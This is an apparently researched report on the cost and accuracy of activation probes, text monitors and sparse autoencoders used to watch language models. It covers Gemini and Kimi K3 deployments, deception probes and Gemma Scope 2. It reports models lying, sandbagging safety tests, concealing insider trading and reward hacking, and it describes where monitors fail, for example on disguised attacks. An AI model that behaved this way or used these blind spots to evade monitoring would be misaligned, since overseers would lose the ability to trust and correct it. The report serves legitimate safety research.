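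In Kramár and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower overall error than the rolling attention probe, 2.04% against 2.64%, although they write in places that their best probes beat the language models. The probe flags fewer harmless security questions, 6.7% against 14.1% for Flash.

The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and the choice of weights strongly affects the results. An earlier version of the metric gave misses a fifth of their current weight. Under that version, rolling attention raised false alarms on only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts but missed 70% of disguised attacks.

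The researchers also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best. It tried about 2,500 designs, rediscovered one similar to MultiMax, and closed about half the gap in test error between an attention probe and the best achievable result. Its final design had an overall error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from rolling attention's. The search needed close supervision. When the researchers used AlphaEvolve to write attack prompts, it sometimes produced prompts so long they crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success.

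### Pairing the probe with a language model

Anthropic's cascade sends every exchange that scores above a single threshold to a text monitor. Google's experiment used two thresholds. The probe alone cleared prompts scoring below the lower threshold and flagged those above the upper one, and a language model judged only the prompts in between.

Widening the gap between the thresholds raises the cost, because the language model processes more prompts. It reduces the error at first, since the probe is least reliable on borderline cases. Past a certain point the error rises again, because the probe classifies the extra prompts more accurately than the language model does. One pairing of a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. For the setting with the fewest errors, the paper gives the share of prompts passed to the language model as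 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

Pairing the probe with Flash worked better than pairing it with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the researchers left most of Pro's reasoning tokens out of its cost.

### What Google deployed

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. They do not say which design Google deployed, what share of traffic it flags or what happens after it flags something. Google's paper gives error rates only for test sets, whereas Anthropic published a month of results from live traffic.

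The published probes also read only the user's input, so they do not check Gemini's answers or interrupt a reply partway through. The researchers say their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Where the labels come from

The training set for the Gemini probes had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and the 41 multi-turn attacks. Cybersecurity specialists selected and labelled the short attacks, along with harmless security questions that resemble attacks. If each attack took five minutes, the 1,928 in the training set would have taken about 160 hours of expert work, and the test sets needed more. Training a probe, by contrast, takes so little compute that the researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the best.

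A language model can replace the specialists when the property is easier to judge. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write about 8,000 training examples in four languages and several tones. The probes used activations from layer 31 of Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B.

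McKenzie and colleagues tested the probes on six existing datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts, red-teaming prompts and conversations where a model uses software tools. The best design in development averaged an AUROC of 0.916. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor caught 55%. Both would be poor at blocking anything on their own, but the probe could serve as the first stage of a cascade.

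The whole project cost about $7,000 in computing, including failed experiments. Generating the data took about three hours, and training a probe took at most two hours on one A100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia.

GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test sets, so a high score partly means that the probe's ratings match GPT-4o's labels. Human annotators who checked a sample mostly agreed with those labels. The probe also learned some shortcuts from the wording. It rated a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably, which suggests that a small sample of real traffic is worth labelling.

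Real examples of the worst behaviour may be rarer than that. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used one to ten positive examples to train probes that detect spam and dishonest answers. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, which are easy to collect, raised the AUROC by about 0.05 over training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

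For spam, they also had a language model write extra positive examples. Adding a modest number of these helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Generating ten or twenty times the number of real examples made the probes worse, probably because they learned the language model's style. Some of the generated messages were nearly identical. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that this success may not carry over to subtler misbehaviour.

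### Whether deception is as cheap to detect

A deception probe takes no more compute to run than a misuse probe, but its examples are harder to label. A security specialist can read a prompt and decide whether it asks for an attack. The text of a false answer does not show whether the model was lying or mistaken, because that depends on what the model believed and perhaps on what it was trying to achieve.

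Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, got around this by telling the model to lie. They trained one probe on Llama-3.3-70B's activations as it processed simple true facts, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to be dishonest. They trained another on short role-plays in which a character had a reason to deceive someone. They tested on more realistic scenarios, including some where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary chat, the probe detected 95–99% of deceptive responses.

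Those scores are far above the ones for high-stakes conversations, and the labels take almost no effort to produce. Later work casts doubt on what the probes had learned. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues rebuilt eight earlier probes and tested them on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When they put true and false answers under the same role-play instruction, the instruction-trained probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and the role-play probe's fell from 0.94 to 0.82.

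One cause seems to be that the probes don't distinguish honesty from obedience. In another test, the model was told to answer in square brackets, and the researchers supplied a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The instruction-trained probe scored 0.17, so it usually rated the wrong but obedient answer as more honest. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that also included cases where the model was told to give a false answer. This probe scored 0.98 on the shared role-play test.

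The role-play test is somewhat unfair to a probe built to detect intent, because it is debatable whether a flat-earther character is lying at all. The bracket test is harder to excuse. It also shows that labels that take little effort to produce can work much better when someone identifies the misleading pattern and adds examples that break it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) similarly found that probes trained on one kind of truthfulness did badly on flattering falsehoods, while a probe trained on every kind in the study did well on all of them. But broadening the training data this way works only for kinds of deception that researchers have already thought of and can produce.

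Developers most want to catch deception that nobody asked for. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors separated instructed lies from truthful answers with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but scored only 0.53 to 0.72 on lies the models told without being instructed to. Such lies were also scarce, making up 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses in the test set for the 70-billion-parameter model.

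Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are not enough on their own. Without such examples, a developer cannot measure how often a deception probe fails, even if the probe works. Detecting deception is therefore not yet as cheap as detecting misuse. Labeling each response reliably may require a separate investigation, and nobody has published what it would cost to build a set large enough to test a probe.

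### Refitting the probe for each model version

A probe trained on one model version may fail on a later one, perhaps sooner if its training data differ from the data it is used on. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study in which, after further reinforcement learning, deception probes still worked within their training domain but weakened outside it. This is weak evidence for continuing to use an old probe on a new model version.

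*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) reports in unusual detail what it takes to move a probe to a new model. The probe detects whether an answer comes from the prompt or from the model's memory. Adding a model took $2.33 in API fees for a language model that prepared the examples, and up to about 10 hours on one A100. Fitting the probe took less than a minute. Most of the GPU time, up to seven hours, was spent finding out which facts the new model already knew, because the labels depended on that.

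Misuse labels avoid this last expense because, like Anthropic's, they can be reused from one model to the next. Deception labels are closer to the case Brink and colleagues describe. They depend on what a particular model believes and how it behaves, so a new version may need new labels.

Brink and colleagues worked with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. If GPU time grows in proportion to active parameters, a model with a trillion would need about 1,250 GPU-hours, which is still trivial for a frontier developer. Brink and colleagues did not count the larger costs. Developers have to test a misuse probe again on each new model before relying on it, and Google's 812 harmless long prompts alone would require running the model on more than 700 million tokens. Developers also have to reset the thresholds, connect the probe to the system that serves the model, and pay people to attack it. As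 attackers find new disguises, specialists have to label new examples, even if the model has not changed.

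## Goodfire's probes on Kimi K3 at a hosting company

Anthropic and Google fitted their probes to closed models, whose activations outsiders cannot normally read. Any company that runs an open model can fit probes to it. Hosting companies often run the largest open models, because few customers have the hardware. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active on each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. The hosting company Baseten has offered it since its release. Customers send and receive text, while the activations stay on the host's chips.

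In October 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire began selling activation monitors for Kimi K3 through Baseten. Goodfire reports that the monitors catch 93% of malicious hacking sessions and flag 5.5% of harmless ones, and that running four probes adds less than 2% to the time users wait. It says monitoring about a million exchanges costs roughly $185, compared with $5,420 for a cheap text monitor and about $200,000 for a premium one. These figures come from the company selling the monitors and cover only one model.

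### What the false alarms cost

The cheap text monitor costs 29 times as much as the probes, and the premium one costs about 1,080 times as much. But a host that acted on every probe alarm would cut off 5.5% of its harmless sessions and soon lose customers, so something has to review the alarms. The table shows the cost if a text monitor does this, assuming that nearly all traffic is harmless and that flagged exchanges are of average length.

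| Text monitor | Reading all million exchanges | Reading the flagged 5.5% | Probes plus review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $5,420 | $298 | $483 |
| Premium | $200,000 | $11,000 | $11,185 |

With review included, the saving falls to a factor of 11 for the cheap monitor and 18 for the premium one. Review costs more than the probes in both cases, so fewer false alarms would save more money than a cheaper probe. The same is true of Anthropic's cascade, where the probe happened to escalate the same share of traffic. A host could also put the cheap monitor between the probes and the premium monitor. If the cheap monitor cleared nine-tenths of the flagged exchanges, the premium monitor would read the remaining 5,500 for $1,100, and the total cost would be about $1,580.

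The actual review bill could be higher, because Goodfire gives its error rates per session and its prices per exchange. An agent sends the model a new request after each command it runs, so one session may contain hundreds of exchanges. A probe is also more likely to raise a false alarm in a longer session, so flagged sessions may be longer than average. If they were three times as long, the review bill would triple.

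It is unclear whether the $185 includes any review, and whether it covers one probe or all four. If each of the four flagged a different 5.5% of harmless traffic, 22% would need review, which would cost about $1,190 with the cheap monitor or $44,000 with the premium one. The comparison also depends on which text monitors Goodfire priced, how much of each conversation they reread and how accurate they are. A premium monitor that made far fewer mistakes might be worth its price for some customers.

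### How many alarms are real

Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious. A million sessions then include 100 malicious ones, and the monitors produce

real alarms = 0.93 × 100 = 93

false alarms = 0.055 × 999,900 ≈ 54,995.

With 93 real alarms and 54,995 false ones, about 0.17% of alarms are real, or 1 in 590. At five minutes per alarm, people would need about 4,600 hours to review them all.

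A text monitor would have to dismiss 99.8% of the false alarms and keep every real one for even half of the remaining alarms to be real. This would be hard because the sessions that wrongly trigger a hacking probe probably contain a lot of legitimate security work, which is also hard for text monitors to classify. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions. At that rate, a text monitor would leave about 7,750 false alarms alongside the 93 real ones.

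The second stage can also discard real attacks. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts but not how often those transcripts reach a human reviewer. If a text monitor confirmed 90% of the attacks that Goodfire's monitors caught, the share of all attacks caught would fall from 93% to 84%.

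The 93% figure depends on the test sessions. A probe usually does best on attacks that resemble its training data, and Google's best published design missed more than 40% of attacks disguised as stories. A customer cannot tell how far the figure would fall against determined attackers without knowing who wrote Goodfire's malicious sessions and whether they were trying to get past a probe.

The same error rates would be excellent where the behaviour is common. If half of all sessions were bad, 94% of the alarms would be correct. Attacks by customers are rarely that common, but cheating by models on their training tasks may well be.

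### Goodfire's study of cheating models

In September, a month before the launch, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) described probes for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the test that determines its reward without doing the task as intended. The researchers ran Kimi K3 and two other open models, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. Their definition seems broad, since its examples include reasoning about hidden tests as well as copying a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

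The starting point was a set of simple, synthetic code examples. The researchers averaged the model's activations over one group of examples and subtracted the average over a contrasting group:

direction = mean activation with cheating − mean activation without cheating.

The result is a list of numbers as long as the activations, which can serve as the weights of a linear probe. This method is among those that take the least compute to build a probe, because training consists only of taking two averages and subtracting one from the other.

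To check what the signal meant, Goodfire looked for the passages of internet text that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another described an image-conversion system that hid information it would need later. These passages suggest that the signal represents a general idea of cheating rather than a quirk of the code examples. But in both cases the model was only reading about cheating, so a probe built on such a signal might flag a user who asks how companies game benchmarks.

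According to Goodfire, the probes caught cases that text monitors reading the models' reasoning missed, and they generalized well beyond their training data. Goodfire calls using a second language model as a judge slow and prohibitively expensive at this scale. But in October it put the price of a cheap text monitor at about half a cent per exchange, so "prohibitively" seems too strong for many customers. The claim is more plausible for a training run, where agents produce enormous amounts of text and a developer may want to stop a bad attempt partway through.

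Goodfire's earlier work with the Japanese company Rakuten, which used probes to find personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents, offers some support for the economic argument. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that probes performed about as well as language-model judges at far lower cost. Probes that read SAE features instead of raw activations generalized much better from synthetic training data to real messages. But personal information is visible in the text and fairly easy to define, so the result is weak evidence about how well probes detect hidden cheating.

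### Reading activations on a busy server

A Kimi K3 activation is a list of 7,168 numbers, so a linear probe at one layer takes about 14,300 FLOPs per token, compared with about 208 billion for a forward pass. Four such probes would add one part in 3.6 million to the arithmetic, far less than 2%. Any noticeable delay from probing comes from getting the activations out of the server.

Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company modified an inference server, a program that runs a model for many users at once, to also save activations. This let the company collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model with a trillion parameters, in one overnight run. That is enough to train a probe, but checking live traffic is harder because users experience every delay.

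The open-source project *ProbeX* provides some measurements of that delay. One developer took them on Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang.

The main obstacle is an optimisation called a CUDA graph. To produce one token, a server has to start a long series of small programs on the chip. When few users are waiting, starting the programs can take longer than running them. A CUDA graph records the series once, and the server replays it with a single command. The standard tool for reading activations is a hook, a piece of Python code that runs whenever a layer finishes. Hooks do not run during a replay, so using them requires switching CUDA graphs off for the entire server.

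With a single request running, switching the graphs off increased the time per token by 194% on vLLM and 76% on SGLang, so a probe that requires this slows the model substantially even if it uses few FLOPs. *ProbeX* keeps the graphs on by adding an operation to the recorded series that copies the chosen layer's activations to a fixed place in memory. The measured slowdown was about zero, and the copied activations were almost identical to those from an ordinary offline run. These results make Goodfire's figure of under 2% plausible, but they don't confirm it for a model as large and unusual as Kimi K3.

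### Cached prompts and compressed numbers

Hosts also save computation by caching prompts. Many requests begin with the same text as an earlier request, such as a company's standing instructions or the previous part of a conversation. The server stores the intermediate results for that text and skips the forward pass over it the next time. The skipped tokens produce no new activations, so a probe that needs those activations can't run on them.

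Caching affects some probes more than others. When the whole prompt is in the cache, the server still recomputes the last token, so a probe that reads only that token works as before. For probes that read earlier tokens, *ProbeX* found that 94.4% of the activations they needed were missing on a test workload whose prompts shared openings. Forcing the server to recompute everything restored the activations but cut the number of requests it could handle by a factor of about 2.2.

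In principle, a host can avoid most of that loss by storing the probe's scores with the cached text. In a standard language model, the activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so later text doesn't change the scores. For a probe that tracks a running average or a maximum, the host needs to store only a few numbers per cached passage. The host would have to discard the stored scores whenever it updated the probe, and a new probe could not check old cached text without another forward pass.

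Compression is a smaller problem. Hosts often save memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits (quantization), which slightly changes the activations. In the *ProbeX* tests, four common methods using 8 or 4 bits did not significantly harm the probes. A crude method that rounds each weight to 4 bits lowered one privacy probe's AUROC by 0.23, which would ruin most detectors.

The developer also found a way to detect such failures without labelling new examples. The method recomputes the difference between average activations on the compressed model and checks whether it still points in the same direction as the original probe. This check found every failure among 53 combinations of probe and compression method and raised no false alarms. However, the developer got the idea for the check from those same 53 combinations, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

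SemiAnalysis notes that Kimi K3 already uses a 4-bit format. If the host serves the model in that format, nothing changes for a probe trained on the 4-bit model. The caching results are less likely to carry over. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains that 69 of the model's 93 attention layers keep a running state that they overwrite as they process text. An ordinary cache has a separate entry for each token, so a server can resume from any point in a saved text, but it can resume from a running state only where it saved a copy. The amount of a prompt that the server recomputes, and that a probe can therefore read, depends on where those copies are.

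### Probes and text monitors on the same replies

Vendors choose which text monitors they compare their probes with. Guan and colleagues at Peking University have no probe to sell, and their comparison on Qwen2.5-32B is more controlled. They trained four probes and one text monitor on the same 20,000 labelled conversations, half safe and half unsafe. They then tested these and Qwen3Guard, an existing text monitor, on 918 replies that Qwen2.5-32B had written to two kinds of jailbreak. Another language model had labelled 384 of the replies harmful.

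The probes read layer 48 of 64 and differed only in how they combined the tokens. The rolling probe averages the scores in each window of 16 tokens and reports the highest average. In the table, *H* is the number of values in an activation (5,120), *L* is the length of the conversation in tokens (442 on average for the probes) and *P* is the number of parameters in the text monitor.

| Monitor | FLOP formula | FLOPs per conversation | AUROC |
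|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 2*H* | 10,200 | 0.972 |
| Averaging probe | *LH* + 2*H* | 2.27 million | 0.982 |
| Rolling probe | 2*LH* + 2*L* | 4.53 million | 0.971 |
| Attention probe | 4*LH* + 5*L* | 9.05 million | 0.965 |
| Fine-tuned text monitor, 7 billion parameters | 2*PL* | 6.99 trillion | 0.995 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 2*PL* | 3.42 trillion | 0.996 |

The rolling probe scores every token. The averaging probe needs about half as much arithmetic because it sums the activations, at *H* additions per token, and scores only their average. The attention probe needs twice as much arithmetic as the rolling probe because it computes both a score and a weight for every token.

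Qwen3Guard therefore takes about 755,000 times as many FLOPs as the rolling probe. By Goodfire's dollar figures, a cheap text monitor costs only 29 times as much as its probes. The two comparisons involve different models and monitors, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Prices also cover data movement, software maintenance and the vendor's margin, which the FLOP formulas leave out. FLOP counts show that a probe can be cheap to run, but they don't reliably predict what a customer will pay.

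The gap in accuracy is larger than the AUROCs suggest. The averaging probe ranks a safe reply above a harmful one in 1.8% of pairs, against 0.4% for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard is a ready-made monitor, yet it beat probes trained specially for the study, which also counts in favour of text monitors. In a comment on the Google DeepMind team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher advises using a language model for most classification tasks. A text monitor is also easier to change, since a new rule may need only a new prompt, whereas a probe needs new examples.

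The thresholds in this study are less reliable than the AUROCs because Guan and colleagues set them using only 89 replies, of which 51 were safe. One false alarm among 51 is already 2%, so they could not accurately target a 1% false-alarm rate. This probably explains part of the averaging probe's 3.9% false-alarm rate on new replies. A hosting company with millions of harmless conversations could set its threshold much more precisely.

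The study supports running probes first and text monitors second, at least for harm that is visible in the reply. OpenAI follows this order in its internal monitoring, with activation probes as "Layer 0".

### When a transcript has to be replayed

The low FLOP counts for probes apply only when the model is already producing the activations. Someone who has only the transcript has to replay it through a model to get activations, and doing this with Qwen2.5-32B takes eight times as much compute as running Qwen3Guard on the text.

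Replay through a different model can also reduce accuracy. Guan and colleagues took replies from two smaller models, ran them through Qwen2.5-32B and applied the probes they had trained on that model. The table gives AUROCs, with the original results in the first row.

| Model that wrote the replies | Averaging probe | Rolling probe | Fine-tuned text monitor | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, no replay | 0.982 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
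| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.844 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.978 |
| Qwen3-4B, with written reasoning | 0.784 | 0.887 | 0.955 | 0.916 |

The text monitors also did worse on the new replies, so replay is not the only cause. But the score of the averaging probe, the best of the four without replay, fell far more than theirs. On replies from the 4-billion-parameter model, both text monitors scored higher than the probes, even though the probes' input included the model's hidden reasoning and the text monitors' input was only the question and the answer.

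Another experiment compared the value of seeing the reasoning with that of reading activations by having monitors predict, before the model replied, whether its answer would be harmful. Text monitors that saw only the prompt performed close to chance. The rolling probe, which read activations from the replayed reasoning, reached an AUROC of 0.696. With the reasoning added, the text monitors reached 0.672 and 0.649, and they were better than the probe at distinguishing harmful from safe attempts at the same prompt. Most of the benefit therefore came from access to the reasoning, which a host running an open model already has as text. The experiment did not test activations from the model that did the reasoning, which might contain more information than a replay can recover.

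Replay also affects the study's result on fine-tuned models, which is its most useful one for hosting companies. Customers often train an open model further, and even training on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Guan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-14B to refuse harmful requests, after which their jailbreaks succeeded 5.8% of the time. After further training on 20,000 harmless examples, the success rate rose to 50%. Blocking every reply that the rolling probe flagged lowered it to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10.8% to 12.4%.

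The attackers in this test did not know about the probe and could not adapt to it. The probe also read activations from Qwen2.5-32B rather than from the 14-billion-parameter model that wrote the replies, so checking a reply took more than twice as many FLOPs as writing it. In a similar test with a smaller model, text monitors gave comparable protection with less compute. To use as little compute as Goodfire advertises, a host would have to fit a probe to the 14-billion-parameter model and check that the probe still worked after each customer's fine-tuning.

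## Gemma Scope 2 and the cost of sparse autoencoders and transcoders

With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers don't have to choose and label a property in advance, but they do have to train a separate network for each layer they want to study and then work out what its features mean. The best-documented recent example is Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders that Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for its open Gemma 3 models.

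### Training an SAE

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation **x**, a list of *d* numbers, into a much longer list **f** of *m* feature values, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild **x** from **f**. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the release's technical paper, write the two steps as

**f** = σ(*W*_enc **x** + *b*_enc)

**x̂** = *W*_dec **f** + *b*_dec.

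*W*_enc has one row of *d* learned numbers for each feature, and *W*_dec has one column of *d* learned numbers for each, called the feature's direction. The *b* terms are learned constants. The decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each active feature's direction by the feature's value and adding up the results.

In Gemma Scope 2, the function σ is a JumpReLU, which keeps a value if it exceeds the feature's learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. If the threshold is 0.5, a value of 0.8 stays the same and a value of 0.3 becomes 0.

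The basic training loss is

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**f**‖₀.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without that penalty, an SAE could reconstruct activations well by using thousands of features at once, and there would be little reason to expect any single feature to be meaningful on its own. McDougall and colleagues used a variant that penalises the squared difference between the number of active features and a target, which was between 10 and 150 depending on the SAE.

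This loss has no term that rewards features a person would recognise. Researchers hope that sparsity will produce them, and it often does, but McDougall and colleagues note that the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality.

### Transcoders

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input **x** and predicts the MLP's output **y**, so the error term becomes ‖**y** − **ŷ**‖². Some transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 also add a term *W*_skip **x** to the prediction. This term handles the part of the output that is linear in the input, and the features account for the rest.

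A cross-layer transcoder covers the MLPs of all layers together. Each feature takes its input from one layer but contributes to the predicted output of that layer and every later one:

**ŷ**ₗ = Σₖ≤ₗ *W*_dec(*k*→*l*) **f**ₖ + *b*ₗ,

where **f**ₖ holds the features of layer *k*. A model may build up one concept over several layers, and separate transcoders would represent it as several features. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single one, which makes for smaller attribution graphs.

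Cross-layer transcoders need many parameters because each feature has a separate decoder direction for every layer it contributes to. A single-layer transcoder with 262,144 features for Gemma 3 27B has about 2.8 billion parameters. A cross-layer transcoder with the same number of features, spread evenly over the model's 62 layers, would have about 46 billion, more than the model itself. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and started from trained single-layer transcoders to save time.

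### What the release took

Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, each with a base and a chat version. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists transcoders for every layer of all ten models, and SAEs for every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to and passes on). Each transcoder and SAE is available with about 16,000 or 262,000 features and at two levels of sparsity. Four layers of each model have further variants, including SAEs with a million features.

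Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the public launch post, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. The parameter total is easy to believe, since the SAEs for the residual stream of the 27-billion-parameter base model alone have about 370 billion. The storage total is also plausible if most of the data is saved activations. At 670 kilobytes per token, the residual-stream activations for 8 billion tokens in that model fill 5.3 petabytes, and that covers only one of the three places in one of the ten models. At a typical cloud list price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing 110 petabytes would cost an outsider $2.2 million a month.

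Google DeepMind has not published the total compute for the release, but a rough estimate is possible. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, and each SAE in the first Gemma Scope, released in 2024, learned from 4 to 16 billion tokens. If a trillion parameters each trained on 8 billion tokens, the total would be

6 × 10¹² × 8 × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs.

The true compute figure for Gemma Scope 2 is probably higher. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the first Gemma Scope used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. Google trained that model on 8 trillion tokens, so 15% comes to roughly 6.6 × 10²² FLOPs. Since the first release stored about a fifth as much data as the second, a few times 10²³ FLOPs is a reasonable guess for Gemma Scope 2.

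Serving a trillion tokens from Gemma 3 27B takes 5.4 × 10²² FLOPs. For a company that serves that many tokens a day, producing the whole Gemma Scope 2 collection would therefore take between one day's and perhaps a week's worth of serving compute, and the company would not need most of the collection. A university group could not get that much compute, which is a good reason for Google to release the results for free.

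Developers of closed models had already trained SAEs with much larger dictionaries, or sets of features. In 2024 Anthropic published work on an SAE with 34 million features for a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI published work on one with 16 million for GPT-4. Larger dictionaries take much more compute to train. For a model with the dimensions of Kimi K3, training one SAE with 262,144 features for each of its 93 layers would take about 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs on 8 billion tokens, or 8% of the compute for serving a trillion tokens. With 34 million features per layer, training would take as much compute as serving ten trillion tokens.

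Developers can sometimes adapt existing SAEs to a new version of a model. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started from the base models' SAEs and trained them a little further on chat data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had compared this shortcut with fully retraining the SAEs in 2025 and found little difference for detecting harmful prompts. A developer who retrains a model from scratch cannot use this shortcut.

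### Running an encoder on live traffic

An operator needs only the encoder to find out which features are active on a token, and running it takes 2*dm* FLOPs per token. The table applies this formula to Gemma 3 27B, which has *d* = 5,376 and uses about 54 billion FLOPs per forward pass.

| Features computed | FLOPs per token | Share of a forward pass | Encoder memory at two bytes per number |
|---|---|---|---|
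| One chosen feature | 10,752 | one part in 5 million | 11 kilobytes |
| 16,384 on one layer | 176 million | 0.3% | 0.18 gigabytes |
| 262,144 on one layer | 2.8 billion | 5.2% | 2.8 gigabytes |
| 16,384 on all 62 layers | 10.9 billion | 20% | 10.9 gigabytes |
| 262,144 on all 62 layers | 175 billion | 324% | 175 gigabytes |

A small dictionary on one layer would take little enough compute to run on all traffic. A large dictionary on one layer takes about a third as much compute as running Gemma 3 4B as a text monitor, so it would have to catch a good deal to justify running it. Running the large dictionary on all layers more than quadruples the compute needed to serve the model, and its encoders take up over three times as much memory as the model's weights.

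The shares are somewhat lower for larger models if the dictionary stays the same size. An encoder with 262,144 features adds 1.8% to a forward pass of Kimi K3. But larger models presumably represent more concepts, and running an encoder with 34 million features at a single layer would take more than twice the compute of Kimi K3's entire forward pass.

The first row of the table matters most for monitoring. Whether feature *i* is active depends only on its own row of *W*_enc, its constant and its threshold. Computing this takes 2*d* FLOPs, the same as any linear probe on that layer, because the computation is a linear probe whose weights came from training the SAE instead of from labelled examples. An operator who already knows which features to watch can discard the rest of the encoder.

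### The price of labels

An operator needs labels to know which features to watch, and a language model usually writes each label in a single attempt. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) compares this method with an agent that tests its labels. The agent writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the model being studied, and revises the label up to four times.

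On 26 features, with OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4o-mini writing the descriptions, a single attempt cost $0.0002 per feature and the agent cost $0.0061. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also used list prices to project the agent's cost with other models, reaching $0.124 per feature for GPT-5.4. That projection is too low because they assumed far fewer tokens than the agent used. The same method gives $0.0019 for GPT-4o-mini, less than a third of the measured cost. GPT-5.4's prices are about 67 times as high as GPT-4o-mini's, so the measured usage implies about $0.41 per feature.

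| Labelling method | Per feature | One million features | One large dictionary on each layer of Gemma 3 27B (16.3 million features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, GPT-4o-mini | $0.0002 | $200 | $3,300 |
| Agent, GPT-4o-mini | $0.0061 | $6,100 | $99,000 |
| Agent, GPT-5.4, as projected | $0.124 | $124,000 | $2.0 million |
| Agent, GPT-5.4, at measured usage | $0.41 | $407,000 | $6.6 million |

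The agent took about three minutes per feature. A million features would take one agent more than five years, but a thousand agents working in parallel could finish in about two days.

It is less clear that the agent's labels are worth 30 times the price of a single attempt. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each feature's first description against its revisions on seven measures. They report that a revision came top for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o-mini. But each feature had up to four revisions, and if all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would come top 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and GPT-4o-mini's revisions did worse. The agent does record the tests behind each label, which would be useful to someone who had to defend a decision based on that label.

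A developer can avoid most of this cost by labelling features only when they turn up in an investigation. Even at $0.41 each, labels for a hundred suspicious features would cost $41.

### SAE features against plain probes

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few of them should be less likely to rely on spurious patterns in its training data. Smith and colleagues tested this in 2025 with detectors for harmful intent in prompts. They trained the detectors on layer 20 activations from Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 examples, and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some test prompts looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

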